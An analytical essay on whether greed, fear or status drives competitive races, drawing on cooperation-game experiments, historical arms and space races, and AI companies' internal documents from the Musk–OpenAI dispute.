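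In *Provision of step-level public goods*, Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989) had 12 groups of five play a public goods game repeatedly. A group received the benefit if at least three members contributed. The experiment compared the standard rules with one version that removed fear and another that removed greed. Both motives reduced contributions, but greed reduced them more.

These results do not establish that greed is the stronger motive. Enforced payment applies to everyone, so it removes a player's own greed and also reduces the player's fear of other people's greed. A refund may instead increase greed, because a player who expects it to reassure the others has more reason to rely on their contributions. The experiments are stronger evidence that enforcement works better than insurance.

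Researchers also use "fear" in several senses. Kurzban et al. (2001) note that Rapoport and Eshed-Levy used it to mean not wanting to waste one's resources, while others used it to mean reluctance to contribute when other people might not. Neither sense includes the fear that a rival will become strong enough to dominate, because no player in these games gains power over another.

### Raising one incentive

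Other experimenters keep both incentives and change their size. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) used four prisoner's dilemmas, varying T and S while holding R and P constant. It found that greed and fear both helped to predict whether people cooperated, though greed had the greater effect, according to Gächter and colleagues. People also cooperated more if they had previously coordinated successfully with others, especially if they had played repeatedly with the same person.

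*The Effects of Greed and Fear in Symmetric and Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemmas* also found that greed had a stronger effect than fear, in a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. Volunteering fell more when the experimenters raised the payoff for letting someone else volunteer than when they raised the payoff players got if nobody volunteered. The same pattern appeared when they changed only a player's own payoffs, but not when they changed only the other player's, so players seem to have paid little attention to what the other player stood to gain.

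In *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, Mantilla (2012) reached a different result with 204 students in Bogotá. He started from a prisoner's dilemma in which both incentives were 100 Colombian pesos, then raised one of them to 500. Either increase made that incentive larger than the 200-peso advantage of joint cooperation over joint defection. Most students played ten rounds of each game, either with a new partner every round or with the same one throughout.

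| Game | T | R | P | S | Cooperation with changing partners | Cooperation with the same partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both incentives 100 | 900 | 800 | 600 | 500 | 20% | 71% |
| Greed incentive 500 | 1,300 | 800 | 600 | 500 | 15% | 55% |
| Fear incentive 500 | 900 | 800 | 600 | 100 | 7% | 57% |

When players changed partners, the extra fear reduced cooperation much more than the extra greed did. The two had about the same overall effect when players kept the same partner, but Mantilla found that fear had a larger effect there too once he accounted for how players responded to their partner's previous move. Players in the high-fear game depended more on a sign that their partner was cooperating.

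Concern for the players' combined payoff, as well as fear, may explain the result. In the high-greed game, a player who cooperates alone gets 500 and gives the partner 1,300. Their total of 1,800 is more than the 1,600 from joint cooperation. In the high-fear game, cooperating alone produces a total of 1,000, less than the 1,200 from joint defection. Someone who cared about the total would therefore be more willing to cooperate alone in the high-greed game, whether or not they were afraid.

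The largest comparison of such results is Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-analysis of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. It uses indices that express the incentives as proportions:

- risk = (P − S) / P
- temptation = (T − R) / T
- efficiency = (R − P) / R

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), risk is 1, temptation is 0.4 and efficiency is about 0.67. Mengel found that risk best explained differences in cooperation between games played once, while temptation best explained differences between games played for a fixed number of rounds.

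Players' expectations may explain part of this pattern, because the greed incentive matters only if the partner cooperates and the fear incentive only if the partner defects. If the partner has a 0.2 chance of cooperating, the average with changing partners in Mantilla's baseline game, raising the greed incentive by 400 adds 80 to the advantage of defecting, while raising the fear incentive by 400 adds 320. With a trusted partner whose chance of cooperating is 0.7, the same increases add 280 for greed and 120 for fear. Greed should therefore matter more, relative to fear, the more players trust each other. But Mantilla's players with fixed partners responded about equally to both incentives, so expectations don't explain the whole pattern.

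### Playing one game or several

Gächter and colleagues re-examined the 73 games in Mengel's data that people played once or with changing partners. Across all 73, cooperation was about 2.5 percentage points lower for every 0.1 increase in risk, and temptation had no effect. But some of the games weren't strict prisoner's dilemmas. In some, a player who cooperated while the other defected earned the same as if both had defected, so there was no fear incentive. Two were games of chicken. In others, the two players together earned at least as much when one exploited the other as when both cooperated.

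Leaving out all of these games cut the estimated effect of risk to about half a point, which could easily be chance. The estimated effect of temptation was much larger, at about 5 points, but too imprecise to rule out chance. Only 36 games remained, so the re-analysis weakens the claim that risk matters most but doesn't show that risk has no effect.

Gächter and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 1,993 participants in total. In a preliminary experiment, 62 people played 15 games, and cooperation ranged from 37% to 77%. It rose by about 4 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in efficiency, while neither risk nor temptation had a clear effect.

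Because the indices were partly correlated across those 15 games, the main experiments used eight games that covered every combination of low and high values of each index. R was always 500 units of experimental money, T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S ranged from 20 to 180. In one experiment, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers recruited online played all eight games and learned only at the end what their partner had chosen. In the other, 1,609 online workers each played one game.

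For each index, the table shows the average of the published cooperation rates for the four games with a low value and for the four with a high value.

| Index (low and high value) | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (0.55 and 0.90) | 38% and 36% | 50% and 48% | 56% and 55% |
| Temptation (0.17 and 0.38) | 41% and 33% | 54% and 44% | 56% and 55% |
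| Efficiency (0.20 and 0.60) | 32% and 42% | 46% and 52% | 52% and 59% |

Temptation clearly reduced cooperation among people who played all eight games, but not among those who played only one. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people who see the top payoff rise from 600 to 800 notice the temptation, whereas those who see only one figure have nothing to compare it with. People who played all eight games might also have thought the experimenters wanted them to react to the changes.

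Mantilla's results fit the idea that incentives matter more when players can compare games. During the first ten rounds with the same partner, cooperation was about 52% whether or not he had raised an incentive. Later, when players had other games to compare, it was 80% in the baseline game and 58% in the two games with a raised incentive. An AI developer that has watched the expected prize grow each year is probably more like a player of several games, so the null result from single games is little reason to dismiss greed.

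Risk made no clear difference in any of the three experiments. Gächter and colleagues think this is because the risk of being exploited matters only to people who expect the other player to defect, and most of those people want to defect anyway. The eight games may also have varied risk too little to show an effect. Mantilla's change in the fear incentive raised the risk index from 0.17 to 0.83, almost twice the increase in the eight games. But the preliminary experiment also covered a wide range of risk and found no clear effect.

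Efficiency was the only index with a positive effect in all three experiments. Many people like equal outcomes and larger total payoffs, and joint cooperation offers both. But Gächter and colleagues measure risk as a proportion of P, which complicates this result because halving P to raise efficiency also halved the fear incentive in monetary terms.

Comparing games with nearly the same fear incentive, 180 and 220, offers a partial check. When T was 600, all three groups cooperated more in the more efficient game, by 7 to 17 points. When T was 800, the students again cooperated more, by 10 points, but both groups of online workers cooperated slightly less. A larger gain from joint cooperation therefore seems to increase cooperation by itself when temptation is low, but less reliably when temptation is high.

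### Why trust mattered in a prisoner's dilemma

In the experiments by Gächter and colleagues, players who expected others to cooperate were more likely to cooperate, although this expectation shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about money. Students whose expectation of cooperation was 10 percentage points higher were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate, even after accounting for the payoffs.

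People who intend to cooperate may assume that others are like them. But Gächter and colleagues cite related experiments in which researchers changed people's expectations directly, with similar results. So a game whose monetary payoffs make it a prisoner's dilemma can be a trust game for someone who would feel bad about exploiting a cooperator. Reassurance might work on such a person even when, judging by the material incentives alone, it should fail.

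Changing the payoffs wouldn't sway everybody. A quarter of the students defected in all eight games, and only 8% cooperated in all of them. Among the online workers, the figures were 17% and 13%. The rest changed their choices from game to game, sometimes inconsistently. About a third of players cooperated at least once when temptation was high but defected in an otherwise comparable game where it was low. Such inconsistency makes small effects harder to detect.

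### Groups compete more than individuals

Companies and governments usually decide as groups, and groups are generally more competitive than individuals. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues concluded this in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) from 130 comparisons between games played by individuals and by groups. They proposed that greed and fear are both stronger between groups than between individuals, and used this to predict when the difference in competitiveness should be largest.

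"Beyond the Group Mind", a 2003 review of experiments, found that groups generally compete more than individuals do. The difference was larger when the opponent could choose freely, or always cooperated, than when experimenters made it reciprocate. Greed more naturally explains competition with an opponent that always cooperates, because a group that notices this has little to fear. A reciprocating opponent weakens both motives, since it punishes exploitation and rewards cooperation.

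The difference was also larger when group members decided jointly rather than separately, when the two sides could communicate freely, and when their interests conflicted sharply. Communication may have widened the difference by helping individuals more than groups, because groups are slower to believe each other's promises and more willing to exploit a side that keeps them. AI companies make joint decisions, can talk to each other and have sharply conflicting commercial interests, so experiments with individuals may overstate how readily these companies would cooperate.

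### Leaders who might lose their position

*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) examined how leaders treat their own group when their power is insecure. *Dominance and Prestige* (Maner and Case, 2016) describes how such experiments work. Researchers put participants in charge of a group task and let them decide how to reward the group's members. They told some leaders that their position was secure and others that the roles might change. In a third condition, everyone had equal authority. The researchers also measured each person's desire for dominance, using statements such as "I would enjoy having authority over people", and, separately, their desire for respect and admiration.

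The leaders in Maner and Mead's five experiments usually served their group's goals. But insecure leaders with a strong desire for dominance withheld valuable information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member, and kept a capable member from influencing a task. Insecure leaders with little desire for dominance did not do these things. Insecurity and a desire for dominance together produced the selfish behaviour, which fits Glaser's view that an actor can be both greedy and afraid.

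The same leaders stopped putting themselves first when their group faced a rival group. Competition with another group thus brought leaders' interests closer to their members'. This might make a company more effective in a race, since its leader would no longer sideline talented people. But it doesn't show that insecure leaders race harder, because their selfish actions were directed at their own members.

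In later experiments from Maner's laboratory, leaders with a strong desire for dominance whose position was insecure watched talented members closely, kept them from forming bonds with others and gave them roles that didn't suit their skills. These studies support the original finding by measuring different behaviours, but they are weaker evidence than independent replications would be because they come from the same research group.

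### From small payments to the control of companies and states

The students in Nottingham earned an average of £4.79, and those in Bogotá about $11, slightly more than a day's minimum wage in Colombia at the time. Gächter and colleagues cite experiments with similar games suggesting that results hold at higher stakes. But even a generous laboratory payment is worth far less than control of a leading AI company.

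Small stakes may hide the effect of fear in particular. The worst result in the eight games was a low payment, and a player who was exploited in one game was no weaker in the next. A state that falls behind in a race may fear that it will never recover. The finding that risk had no effect in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence against fear of losing power as a motive. The greed incentive is also far larger in a real race, and these experiments can't show whether greed's influence would grow faster or more slowly than fear's as the stakes rise.

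The use of students seems to be a smaller problem for the direction of the results than for the amount of cooperation. The online workers were a more varied group than the students, and they cooperated in 3.91 of the eight games on average, compared with 2.96 for the students. Yet greater temptation reduced cooperation and greater efficiency raised it in both groups. (About a quarter of the online workers dropped out during that experiment, which makes the comparison less certain.)

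Heads of companies and states may differ from both groups in ways that matter more. If Russell was right that the people who love power most tend to reach the top, dominance-seekers like those Maner and Mead studied would be more common among leaders than in a random sample. Leaders also deal with rivals they know, and they usually need the support of boards, investors or voters. Ahn and colleagues' finding suggests that a history of successful coordination between two leaders could help them cooperate, but Wildschut and colleagues' results suggest that the groups they represent could make cooperation harder.

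The players also knew their payoffs, whereas AI developers disagree about what racing and restraint would bring. One may believe joint racing ends in catastrophe, while another believes it can manage the danger. Even a precise laboratory estimate of how people respond to the greed and fear incentives would not show how large either incentive is for a particular developer.

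## What past arms and technology races show about motives

Past races had the enormous stakes that laboratory games lack, but no experimenter set the payoffs, so historians must infer motives from what people did and said. Neither is a good guide, because greedy and frightened states both build weapons and say they are afraid.

### Four tests

The motives are easier to tell apart in situations where they should lead to different conduct.

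| Situation | Security-seeker | Greedy actor | Status-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat disappears | Slows down | Continues | Continues if anyone else is close in rank |
| It is well ahead | Slows down if the lead is secure | Uses the lead to get more | Relaxes until someone threatens its rank |
| Rivals offer mutual inspection | Accepts if it can protect vital secrets | Refuses or cheats | Accepts if the terms treat it as an equal |
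| It can buy rank that brings neither safety nor profit | Declines | Declines | Pays |

None of these tests is decisive. Suppose that 80% of greedy states would keep building after a threat disappeared, and that 40% of security-seekers would too, because they had signed contracts or doubted that the threat was gone. An observer who saw a state keep building should then raise the chance that it is greedy from 50% to only 67%. A state can also find a new threat as the old one fades, and the people who build its weapons may have motives of their own.

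### The atomic bomb after the German threat

The United States and Britain started building an atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American-led bomb effort, the Manhattan Project, to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he was unhappy about the work but carried on because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that they had given up on a bomb long before, and according to *Rotblat Account*, he left before Christmas.

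Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb, as the first test predicts a security-seeker would. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point. Rotblat later wrote that the reason colleagues most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, or feared for their careers if they left. This is one dissenter's recollection after forty years, but if it is right, many people kept the project going for reasons that had little to do with greed, status or fear of a rival.

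The American government's motives are harder to judge, because the war with Japan went on until August 1945 and the Soviet Union was becoming a rival. The Independent recounts that Rotblat overheard an American general say the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. One remark can't establish what the president intended. Even if it reflected policy, the government might have wanted to subdue the Soviet Union because it feared Soviet power or because it wanted to dominate the postwar world. The evidence therefore lets us distinguish Rotblat's motives but not those of the government he worked for.

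### The missile gap that wasn't there

In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy accused President Eisenhower of letting the Soviet Union take the lead in long-range missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in an interview published by the National Security Archive that it took him about three weeks in office to discover that the "missile gap" was in America's favour. Kennedy had believed Air Force figures that were much higher than the CIA's.

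By September 1961, better intelligence supported McNamara. A *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, though the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and estimated about 50. The United States had 42 intercontinental missiles, 80 missiles on submarines and 1,720 bombers, according to McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written the same month.

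In that memorandum, McNamara nevertheless recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines by mid-1967. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* gives the Eisenhower administration's goals as 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964 and 19 Polaris submarines, which would have carried 16 missiles each, or 304 in total. The dates differ, but the planned force had clearly grown even though the estimated threat had shrunk.

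Fear could also explain this, even though it looks like greed, because the intelligence agencies still expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and thought the Soviet Union could then add 100 or even 150 a year. McNamara explained in the interview that a new force takes about seven years to design, buy and deploy. He couldn't know what Soviet leaders would want by then, so he planned for what they would be able to build. They built less than they could have, and the United States ended up with more than it needed to deter them. He thought this excess then provoked a massive Soviet build-up, which is consistent with the security dilemma.

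His later account makes the plan sound more defensive than it was. In the interview, he said the only aim was to be able to strike back after a Soviet attack. But in 1961 he had also wanted to hit Soviet bases and missile sites after such an attack, and hoped for "a substantial military superiority" even then. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reports that most of the advisers who had reviewed the plan thought it larger than purely military reasons could justify. They asked whether 29 submarines threatening about 150 cities might deter as well as 41 threatening 200. The Bureau of the Budget and a White House adviser argued unsuccessfully for cuts.

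Later calculations supported the doubters. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, the budget director compared forces of different sizes for 1969. With 950 Minuteman missiles, American forces could expect to kill 158 million people in the Soviet Union. Adding 450 missiles would raise the number to 165 million. With no Minuteman missiles, it would still be 115 million.

Domestic pressure is part of the explanation. Kennedy's advisers noted that many Americans believed security required ever more missiles, so cutting the programme could have lost him votes. Military commanders also wanted far more missiles than he did. McNamara recalled the head of the Strategic Air Command telling Kennedy what would happen "when we get the ten thousand" Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had already cut that request to 3,000, and McNamara then cut it to 1,000.

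The second test gives some evidence against greed. McNamara rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He thought it infeasible, but also feared that Soviet leaders would find it intolerable and start an arms race. The United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1967 and let the Soviet Union overtake it in land-based missiles a few years later. An insatiable state would have been very unlikely to do that. But the United States also began putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, so it had not given up competing.

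The case also shows a limit of the inspection test, because leaders may refuse inspection for fear of revealing that their state is weak. Soviet leaders had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection, and many Americans took this as evidence of aggressive plans. But Soviet propaganda had exaggerated the country's missile strength, and inspection would have exposed the exaggeration.

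Fear of what the Soviet Union might build, a wish for superiority and domestic politics can all explain the US nuclear build-up. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that security depended on assuming "a worst plausible case". Planners who follow that rule can keep building for years after the evidence of a threat has weakened, even if they only want to be safe.

### Buying first place on the moon

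On 12 April 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Eight days later, President Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether any space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win" (*Memorandum for Vice President*, 1961). He was choosing a contest mainly by whether the United States could win it. NASA saw no chance of launching a crewed laboratory before the Soviet Union but some chance of being first to send people around the moon (*Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*). Johnson replied that, with a strong effort, the United States might also be first to land there, by 1966 or 1967.

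Johnson expected the faster programme to cost about $1 billion a year more than existing plans. Kennedy asked Congress for more than $22 billion for Project Apollo, according to the JFK Library (2018). In November 1962, he privately told NASA's leaders that he was "not that interested in space" and supported the lunar programme because the Soviet Union had made it "a test of the system" (The Space Review quotes the recording). Eisenhower had faced the same rival, but in December 1960 he told his advisers that he didn't care whether a man ever reached the moon. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was therefore not enough to produce Apollo without a president who wanted to win this contest.

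Apollo comes close to passing the fourth test, because a moon landing promised little profit or direct military benefit. But Johnson gave a practical reason for wanting the prestige. In *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), he argued that other countries would align themselves with whichever power they expected to lead the world. He also warned that the Soviet lead might soon be too large to reverse. In this view, the United States would have lost allies and power if it had lost first place.

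Kennedy was not always set on winning. A recording released by the JFK Library (2011) shows him telling NASA's head, James Webb, in September 1963 that the programme would "look like a stunt" without a military use. Critics were attacking its cost, and he was preparing to run for re-election. Two days later, at the United Nations, he proposed a joint American and Soviet expedition to the moon. The offer suggests that being first was not his main aim, unless he expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

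The United States won the race to the moon in July 1969, cancelled three of the planned later missions and made its last landing in December 1972. If American leaders had wanted the moon for its resources or military value, they would have had a reason to stay after winning. They behaved more as if their goal was to be first. Apollo is good evidence that a government will spend heavily on status, but it doesn't settle whether the government wanted status for its own sake or for the allies and influence that came with it.

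### Battleships for safety or recognition

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under navy laws of 1898 and 1900. In 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, and the two countries competed to build ships of the new type. Germany planned four a year from 1908, and Britain responded with eight in its programme for 1909. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers, and Germany about 17.

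The older explanation for the Anglo-German naval race is that both countries wanted security. Britain imported much of its food and could not safely let a rival control the seas around it. The British navy could cut off Germany's sea trade, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz argued that Britain would not dare to attack a fleet that could inflict heavy losses. But the fleet seems to have made Germany less safe. Britain settled disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, and moved its best ships to the North Sea. Germany's most dangerous neighbours were France and Russia, and battleships were of little use against their armies.

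Michelle Murray's theory of recognition fits this better. She argues that German leaders wanted Britain to accept their country as a world power, and that they saw a battle fleet as something world powers had. That would explain why they paid for so many ships that made Germany no safer. In 1912, Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, called the German fleet a luxury and the British one a necessity. If Murray is right, such remarks made agreement harder, because they denied Germany the standing it was building ships to gain. Greed may also have played a part, since German steelmakers and shipbuilders profited from the contracts and supported the campaign for a larger navy.

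The negotiations of 1912 don't show whether fear or greed drove Germany. Germany offered to build warships more slowly if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. It could have wanted this promise out of fear, to avoid fighting three great powers at once, or out of greed, to defeat France without British interference. Britain refused. Churchill then proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither side would start new battleships. This would have saved both countries money but kept Britain ahead, and Germany didn't accept.

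From 1912, Germany gave priority to its army and fell further behind at sea. This suggests that its leaders could do without naval status when they felt threatened on land. It is also consistent with a state that sought security and had decided its greatest danger was on land. Germany never had a period in which one motive disappeared and the others remained, so the race is consistent with greed, fear and status.

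### Counting the motives for war

To avoid choosing only cases that suited an argument, Lebow (2010) tried to include every relevant war since 1648 in *Why Nations Fight*. His data set contains 94 wars between states that involved great or rising powers and met a minimum number of battle deaths. For each war, he identified the states that started it and judged their motives from historical evidence. He counted more than one motive where he thought it necessary, which brought the total to 107 motives.

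| Motive | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other, such as domestic politics | 7 | 7% |

In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow concludes that the evidence gives no support to balance-of-power theories or rationalist explanations of war. He explains the importance of standing partly by people's attachment to their states. In LSE's *Most wars are not fought for reasons of security or material interests* (2013), he wrote that people feel better about themselves when their country wins.

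The weak point is how Lebow codes motives. A king who attacks a neighbour may want both glory and a safer border, and another historian could classify the same war differently. The categories also overlap. Lebow classifies a war as revenge if it was fought to get even with a state that had earlier seized territory, but recovering that territory may also serve security or material interest. He didn't test his results for statistical significance, arguing that he had every relevant war, not a sample. That reasonably answers worries about sampling, but it doesn't address errors in judging motives.

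His ranking would hold even with a fair number of such errors. He would have to have miscoded 21 of the 62 standing motives, about a third, for security to draw nearly level, at 40 to 41. That could happen if he consistently read talk of honour as a sign of the real motive. His data set also covers only wars, so it leaves out races that ended without one, including Apollo and the missile build-up, and its percentages don't measure how often status drives races.

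### A secret programme after a treaty

In 1969, President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme and ordered its stocks destroyed. In April 1972, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1974, an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention.

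Status is a poor explanation, because nobody can admire a weapon they don't know about. Deterrence doesn't explain the secrecy either, because a weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy suspects it exists. Greed looks more plausible, since the Soviet Union took the opportunity to get ahead after its main rival had given up its weapons.

However, some of those involved seem to have been afraid. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the United States still had a secret programme of its own. He changed his mind only when he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. The convention had no inspection system, so Soviet officials who distrusted the American announcement had no good way to check it. Officials could therefore support the programme out of either fear or greed for almost twenty years.

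Alibek's visit in effect applied the first test to one person. He stopped supporting the programme when the threat he believed in disappeared, and he moved to the United States the following year. In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits broke down within a few years and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. That refusal is some evidence against the view that fear was the only motive, although Russia may also have been hiding the extent of past violations. The programme's history helps distinguish status from the other motives much more than it helps distinguish greed from fear.

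### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race after the First World War. In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a detailed proposal to stop it. The three countries would scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, finished or under construction, totaling almost 1.9 million tons. The United States would give up 15 new ships on which it had already spent more than $330 million.

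The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. It limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers and, with a few exceptions, banned building new ones for ten years.

| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | about 1.7 |
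| Italy | 175,000 | about 1.7 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 saved all its signatories money. Japan had been spending close to a third of its government budget on its navy, and the American Congress was unwilling to pay for the fleet that American admirals wanted. Signing is therefore weak evidence about motives. The treaty had no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for battleships, which take years to build in shipyards that foreign observers can watch.

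Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, citing security. Its naval planners thought an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would have been 43% stronger than Japan's under a 70% ratio, and 67% stronger under a 60% ratio. Japan accepted 60% when the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan much harder. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew it would settle for 60%. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, thought Japan could not afford to compete with American shipyards and would be safer if both fleets were limited.

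Another member of the delegation, Admiral Katō Kanji, objected to the ratio partly because he thought that Japan, as a sovereign country, had a right to equality. Many officers came to resent the ratio as a sign that the other powers ranked Japan below them. Meanwhile, the competition moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, allowed Japan almost 70% of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, but only about 60% in the heaviest cruisers. Nationalists were furious, and one of them shot the prime minister that November.

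In 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit on its navy as the United States and Britain. Both countries refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Security does little to explain this decision, because if Japan had only wanted to be safe, it would have had more reason than the United States to keep the limits. Without them, it had to compete in shipbuilding with a rival whose economy was far larger, and in 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the American fleet by about 70%.

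Status explains Japan's demand for equality, and greed explains why it wanted a navy free of limits, since it had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and had further ambitions in China. Optimism also played a part, because some officers hoped that giant battleships would make up for a smaller fleet. The case lets us distinguish security from status and greed, but only as motives of the people then in charge. Katō Tomosaburō had died in 1923, and by 1934 the navy had forced out many of the senior officers who shared his view.

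## What AI companies' words and conduct show about motives

AI companies write a great deal about their motives, but mostly for customers, investors and regulators. Internal documents are better evidence, because their writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. Conduct can be better still if the company gave something up and a company with another motive would have acted differently.

Many private documents became public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and resigned as its co-chair in 2018. He later sued it for turning from a non-profit into a profit-making business. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury didn't rule on whether his complaint was justified. Each side had published the passages that suited it. OpenAI selected most of the emails and notes below during its dispute with Musk, who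 had become a competitor by starting his own AI company, xAI, in 2023.

### Fear of an AI dictatorship

Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Musk in May 2015 as a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to The Standard's *Elon Musk trial against Sam Altman to reveal OpenAI power struggle*. The founders wanted to benefit humanity and to fend off rivals such as Google, which owned Demis Hassabis's laboratory, DeepMind. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of success was rising every year and that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. McNamara planned missiles by much the same rule, which can keep a frightened competitor racing even when it has little evidence about its rivals.

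By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had come to fear Musk as well. They wrote to him that they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead. He had told them he didn't want to control the final system, but they expected him to keep control once the company got close to building it. Fearon described the same commitment problem between states.

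Fear of losing power predicted these letters well. The desire for profit predicted much less, because OpenAI was still a non-profit when it began to race. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI would need to have the best results in the field every year, increase its stock of specialised chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The competition view explains most of this list as an effort to keep up, but keeping up doesn't require an *overwhelming* advantage. Mearsheimer would expect a frightened actor to want one as much as a greedy actor would.

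Fear also helped to bring in investors. Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed becoming a for-profit company in 2018. The founders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and Brockman later reported that people were much more willing to invest than to donate. Taking money from investors who expected a return gave the company a commercial reason to race, even if its founders, who had raced partly out of fear, stopped being afraid.

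Fear of catastrophe also appears in the private papers. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook and refuse to destroy the world in a close race. He considered extinction worse than domination by a rival, as Arthur Compton did when he discussed the atomic bomb. OpenAI had little to sell at the time, so this is better evidence of sincerity than a similar sentence in a public essay. But the same email proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. Brockman seems to have thought safety would keep pace, since he also wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve it, at least broadly, within three years.

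### Money and first place in private notes

OpenAI says Musk demanded majority ownership, full control and the title of chief executive. It also says he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, which counts as greed in the sense used here because the city would not protect him from a rival. His demand for the title looks more like a wish for status. Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that he had said he hated being a chief executive but needed to be one so that everyone would know who was in charge.

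However, according to OpenAI, Musk later declined several offers of shares in its for-profit arm. That counts against money as his main motive, though he may have had little interest in a minority share of a company he couldn't control.

His co-founders had financial motives too. In the same letter, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions. They said this was why they hadn't resisted Musk's demand for control earlier, since their own shares had seemed good enough. Around that time Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" At the trial he testified about a plan that would have given him and Sutskever 11% each and Musk a bare majority, Local News Matters reported. An undiluted 11% would have been worth $1 billion once the company was valued at about $9.1 billion.

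Some of Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017 mix the motives within a page or two. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from them than Musk's lawyers had quoted. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a profit-making company with a public purpose. He worried that their "great position of power" could vanish very quickly. He also wrote that raising the money themselves would show Musk that they could outperform him "even at something he's great at". The first remark fits greed (or the need for capital), the second fear of losing power, and the third status.

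He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI announced a profit-making arm in March 2019, after Musk had left. The company replies that nobody promised Musk that it would remain a pure non-profit, and that the founders first tried to raise money for the non-profit.

Notes like these prove that a motive was present, but not that it determined any decision. The founders' choices are slightly better evidence. They rejected Musk's terms, although they expected him to improve their chances of success. They then rejected a merger with his car company, Tesla, that would have immediately given them a billion-dollar budget. People who wanted only money would have found both offers hard to refuse. OpenAI says the founders rejected Musk's terms because they feared that one man would control AGI. That explains the refusal better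 than a desire for money does, but so does the founders' wish to keep control themselves. OpenAI says its team rejected the merger because they didn't want to work at Tesla.

### A broken promise and three acts of restraint

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

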